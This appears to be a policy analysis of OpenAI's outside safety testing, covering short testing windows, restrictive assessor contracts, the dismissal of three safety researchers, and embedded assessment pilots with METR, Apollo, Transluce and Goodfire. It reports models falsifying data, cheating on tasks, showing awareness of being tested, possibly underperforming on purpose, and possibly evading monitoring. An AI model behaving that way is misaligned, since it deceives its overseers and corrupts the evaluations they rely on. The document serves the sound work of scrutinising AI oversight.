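| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | "Limited", number of days unpublished | Unpublished | Finish testing how well monitors can follow the model when it works as an agent |

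METR had six days to test o1-preview and a week to test an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, both before the *Financial Times* story. It had longer for later models, with at least 15 days for o3, three weeks for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025.

The figures for 2026 are lower, but they come from other testers, so they do not show a trend. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had eight days with two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Apollo had three days with Astra, the shortest period in the table, and could read the model's reasoning for only two of them. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. SecureBio and the security firm Irregular also tested Astra, but OpenAI did not publish how long either had. METR lists no evaluation of Astra in *Our current approach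 to assessing risks of loss of control*.

For comparison, the European Union's code of practice suggests "at least 20 business days" for most serious risks and evaluation methods. OpenAI came closest with GPT-5. METR received its first checkpoint 20 working days before the release, though its work took three weeks and it is unclear whether it kept access until the end. Other developers have also fallen short. Anthropic, for example, gave the UK institute three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

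The time left after testing also matters. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before its release and delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its launch. A developer could block a specific misuse in that time, but it could hardly retrain a model and have outsiders test it again without delaying the launch.

### What a short window rules out

Testers can collect a lot of data in a few days if the developer allows it, which is another reason not to judge access by days alone. Apollo ran one test on Astra 10,000 times and found that the model falsified data in 17 runs, which Apollo could easily have missed with only a few hundred runs. With o3, OpenAI capped outside assessors' queries, though at a higher limit than ordinary customers had.

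Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, because Apollo had so little time and the model showed awareness of being tested. Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in about 40 to 50 per cent of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and it may have behaved well because it noticed the test. To find out more, Apollo would have had to build and run more realistic tests.

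When time is short, testers often drop new experiments first. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

Long tasks are also hard to fit into a short testing window. When OpenAI had Astra attack a web browser in a laboratory, the model took 29 hours to produce its first working exploit, against a build that turned out to lack some protections. It took another 12 hours to produce one that worked on the official release, for a total of 41 hours, more than half of a three-day window. Testers can run many copies at once, but they have to wait for the first attempt to finish before they can learn from it and design a better one. Fine-tuning a model on specialist data, or measuring whether it helps novices in a real laboratory, takes even longer.

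More testing time would not solve every problem. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that future models might misbehave less often only because training had taught them to evade monitoring. It considered this "impossible to validate" through traditional pre-release testing of any length, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

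## What outside testers may see and publish

OpenAI decides how much access outsiders get to its systems and, to a large extent, what they may tell the public. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes three forms of outside assessment.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to study a risk such as hacking or deception. For GPT-5, teams working on cybersecurity and biology had access to versions with and without the usual safeguards, and several groups could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

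A methodology review is for experiments that few outsiders have the equipment to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible and asked assessors to criticise its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and explained why it rejected some recommendations. Reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment, but they have to take OpenAI's data largely on trust.

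OpenAI calls the third form of external testing "subject-matter expert probing". For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts tested their own biological scenarios on a model that refuses nothing, and scored how much the model would help a novice. The experts contributed judgements to OpenAI's assessment but did not write their own.

### The contracts

In the same post, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. An assessor may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but must first submit it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". The assessor also may not disclose confidential information without permission, and OpenAI defines this to include its unreleased models, their outputs and anything the assessor creates or discovers by using them.

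A model is no longer "non-public" once OpenAI has released it. But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots", and outsiders often test early checkpoints. If an assessor found a dangerous behaviour in a checkpoint and OpenAI then launched a later version, the checkpoint results would apparently remain confidential. Under one of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would probably be obsolete.

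The terms of the agreement are themselves confidential, so an assessor bound by this clause would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had agreed to leave out.

The contract gives OpenAI more power over assessors' reports than its reasons for reviewing them justify. The reasons are sensible. Assessors sometimes handle models without safeguards and see unpublished technical information, so a careless report could help an attacker or a competitor. It could also be wrong. OpenAI writes that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit it to those grounds. As written, the clause would allow OpenAI to refuse approval because a report was embarrassing.

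Some evidence suggests that OpenAI doesn't use its power of review to block unflattering reports. METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published work after OpenAI reviewed it, including METR's unflattering report on GPT-5.6 Sol. However, outsiders would struggle to discover that a report had been blocked.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some decline, including METR, which accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though OpenAI and other companies have given it access and tokens (the units in which companies measure the use of a model). OpenAI's rule about payment removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but even assessors who take no money have a less direct one, because they can't study an unreleased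 model unless OpenAI invites them back.

METR used a somewhat different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies shared their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This approval process lets a company withhold facts but gives it less say over METR's conclusions.

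### What OpenAI asks of assessors

In its guide *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks outside testers to state exactly which claim a test supports. A test may estimate the most a model can do, compare several models under equal conditions, or measure how well safeguards withstand attack. Each kind of test needs a different "harness", OpenAI's word for the tools, memory and other software around a model that let it carry out a task.

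The token budget a tester chooses can change the result a good deal. When the UK institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the new limit. A tester who had stopped at 10 million could honestly have reported the score, but could not have claimed it was the best the model could do.

OpenAI also wants assessors to check for misleading scores. A model may cheat, refuse the task, remember the answer from its training or underperform on purpose, and some tasks are impossible because a file is missing. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to 6 once reviewers discounted the cheating. Cheating later made METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable too. GPT-5.5 answered correctly even when Apollo gave it a reason to underperform, but it seemed aware that it was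 being tested in 52 per cent of the samples. Astra, a later model, also often seemed aware of being tested.

This is good advice, and it would make reports easier to judge. But OpenAI wants the details published "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and its contracts give it the final say on those. The guide also sets aside how to test for misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions), which six months later was the main thing OpenAI asked outsiders to assess.

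On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published its priorities and principles for this broader work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants outsiders to examine its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. They would look at training and internal use as well as public release. OpenAI also wants them to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, which usually means testers know part of how a system works.

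Under the principles, a developer would have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and could ask for redactions. Security researchers routinely give software companies time to repair a flaw because criminals could otherwise exploit it first. That reason doesn't apply to every finding. If an assessor discovers that staff skipped a required test, publishing this does little to help attackers, and a delay mostly protects the company's reputation.

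### The pledge and the dismissals

On 12 September, ten days before the principles appeared, Altman had promised more, saying that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to its internal systems. He made the promise after details of the Hugging Face incident came out and after Anthropic had made a similar pledge.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders wanted this. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do its worst damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

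"Employee-like" is a loose standard, however. An employee can usually read internal discussions and ask a colleague what went wrong, but an evaluator also needs the right to publish the answer, which an employee does not have.

The limits on what employees could tell outsiders soon became the subject of a public dispute. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, TechCrunch and CNBC. On 1 October the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI replied the next day that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

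The letter by Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* suggests that METR was at least part of the dispute. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. The three wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during that work, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni had discussed limits on hard-to-monitor models with people at other organisations. By their account, he did so in coordination with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox because the IT department had failed to remove her access, and she reported it within minutes. They also denied leaking a story about new model designs to The Information, a technology news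 site.

Outsiders can't tell who is right from a letter and a company statement. Companies need to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and three people defending their reputations are not neutral witnesses. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) takes the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous, but Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, and his conclusion depends on the researchers' account being accurate.

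The letter's warning about the effect on others doesn't depend on who is right. Staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator are safest saying very little, so an outside evaluator working in the building would learn much less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set clear rules for such contacts and to keep Altman's pledge. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow what auditors could see.

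### Four embedded assessments

OpenAI continued its work with METR. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR as one of four organisations whose staff would become embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems. The others are Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

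Transluce has the most detailed published terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from safety cases. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and a workspace.

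Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's most advanced internal model deceived its users, the published report would omit that finding, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see it in the complete version. Disputes can also go to that committee, so its independence from OpenAI's management is important.

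METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which METR can sample the run's checkpoints, its records of what the model did, and its logs of suspected misbehaviour, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

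Goodfire will analyse the inside of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings as it goes on. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may still make models safer, but it gives the public much less of a check on OpenAI than a Goodfire report written for outsiders would.

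### What Apollo may say

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team is to test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. For the first stage, OpenAI promised the team selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

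Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

A stricter rule applies to what employees tell the team. Suppose an engineer mentions that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can ask OpenAI for an "attestation", a formal statement confirming the fact, or look for independent proof, for example in the training records. If OpenAI refuses and the records don't settle the matter, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers probably wouldn't learn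 what the engineer had said.

OpenAI has a fair argument for this rule, since an engineer may be mistaken or may have seen only part of a project. The rule on unfavourable findings is a clear improvement on the 2025 contract language, but it will be hard to enforce. Almost all of Apollo's evidence will come from confidential records, so OpenAI could nearly always cite confidentiality to justify a redaction. A damaging conclusion might then appear without the evidence behind it, and OpenAI could dismiss it as unsupported.

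Testers' right to describe the limits on what they may see and publish may matter more. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to an agreement. Under the 2025 excerpts, even the terms of the agreement were secret, whereas Apollo and Transluce have both published theirs.

### The argument over access

Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said the assessors' scopes were very narrow and only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read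 OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other.

The restriction on contacts is the most serious of these. Assessors use interviews partly to find out what to ask about, and employees with worries that management doesn't share are the least likely to feel comfortable with OpenAI listening in. With an approved list, the people on it at least know they may speak, which is some of the clarity the dismissed researchers had asked for. OpenAI has a better case for some limits on access to Slack, because the messages must include a lot of personal and commercial material unrelated to safety. It could still let assessors search the channels of the teams they are studying.

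OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot, and no law required OpenAI to run one, but Altman did not promise a pilot. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, and notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge of 12 September.

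By early December, the assessors had joined the disagreement. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" OpenAI intended to give. He said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence the decision during the talks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

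Chen's word "initial" allows for more access later, so the two accounts may be closer than they sound. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't do what OpenAI announced. Records from one part of one model's training might help with the first of the four claims, but they can't show whether models attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims". The public learned of the problem within three weeks because Apollo was free to talk about it. Chen's reaction suggests that an assessor who speaks publicly could lose some of OpenAI's goodwill, which Apollo needs to get the rest of the access.

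*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four AI Assurance Levels that can be used to assess these arrangements. The lowest, AAL-1, covers audits of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest, AAL-4, means continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The paper came out ten months before the pilots, so any placement of them on the scale is an inference. Transluce's six-week pilot and Apollo's four-month pilot look closest to AAL-1 because each has a fixed end and a narrow subject, although their access to training records and staff goes beyond what outsiders had in most earlier tests. Both seem far from the upper levels. OpenAI selects the records, approves the contacts and decides on requests for more, so an assessor would have little chance of finding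 something the company wanted to hide.
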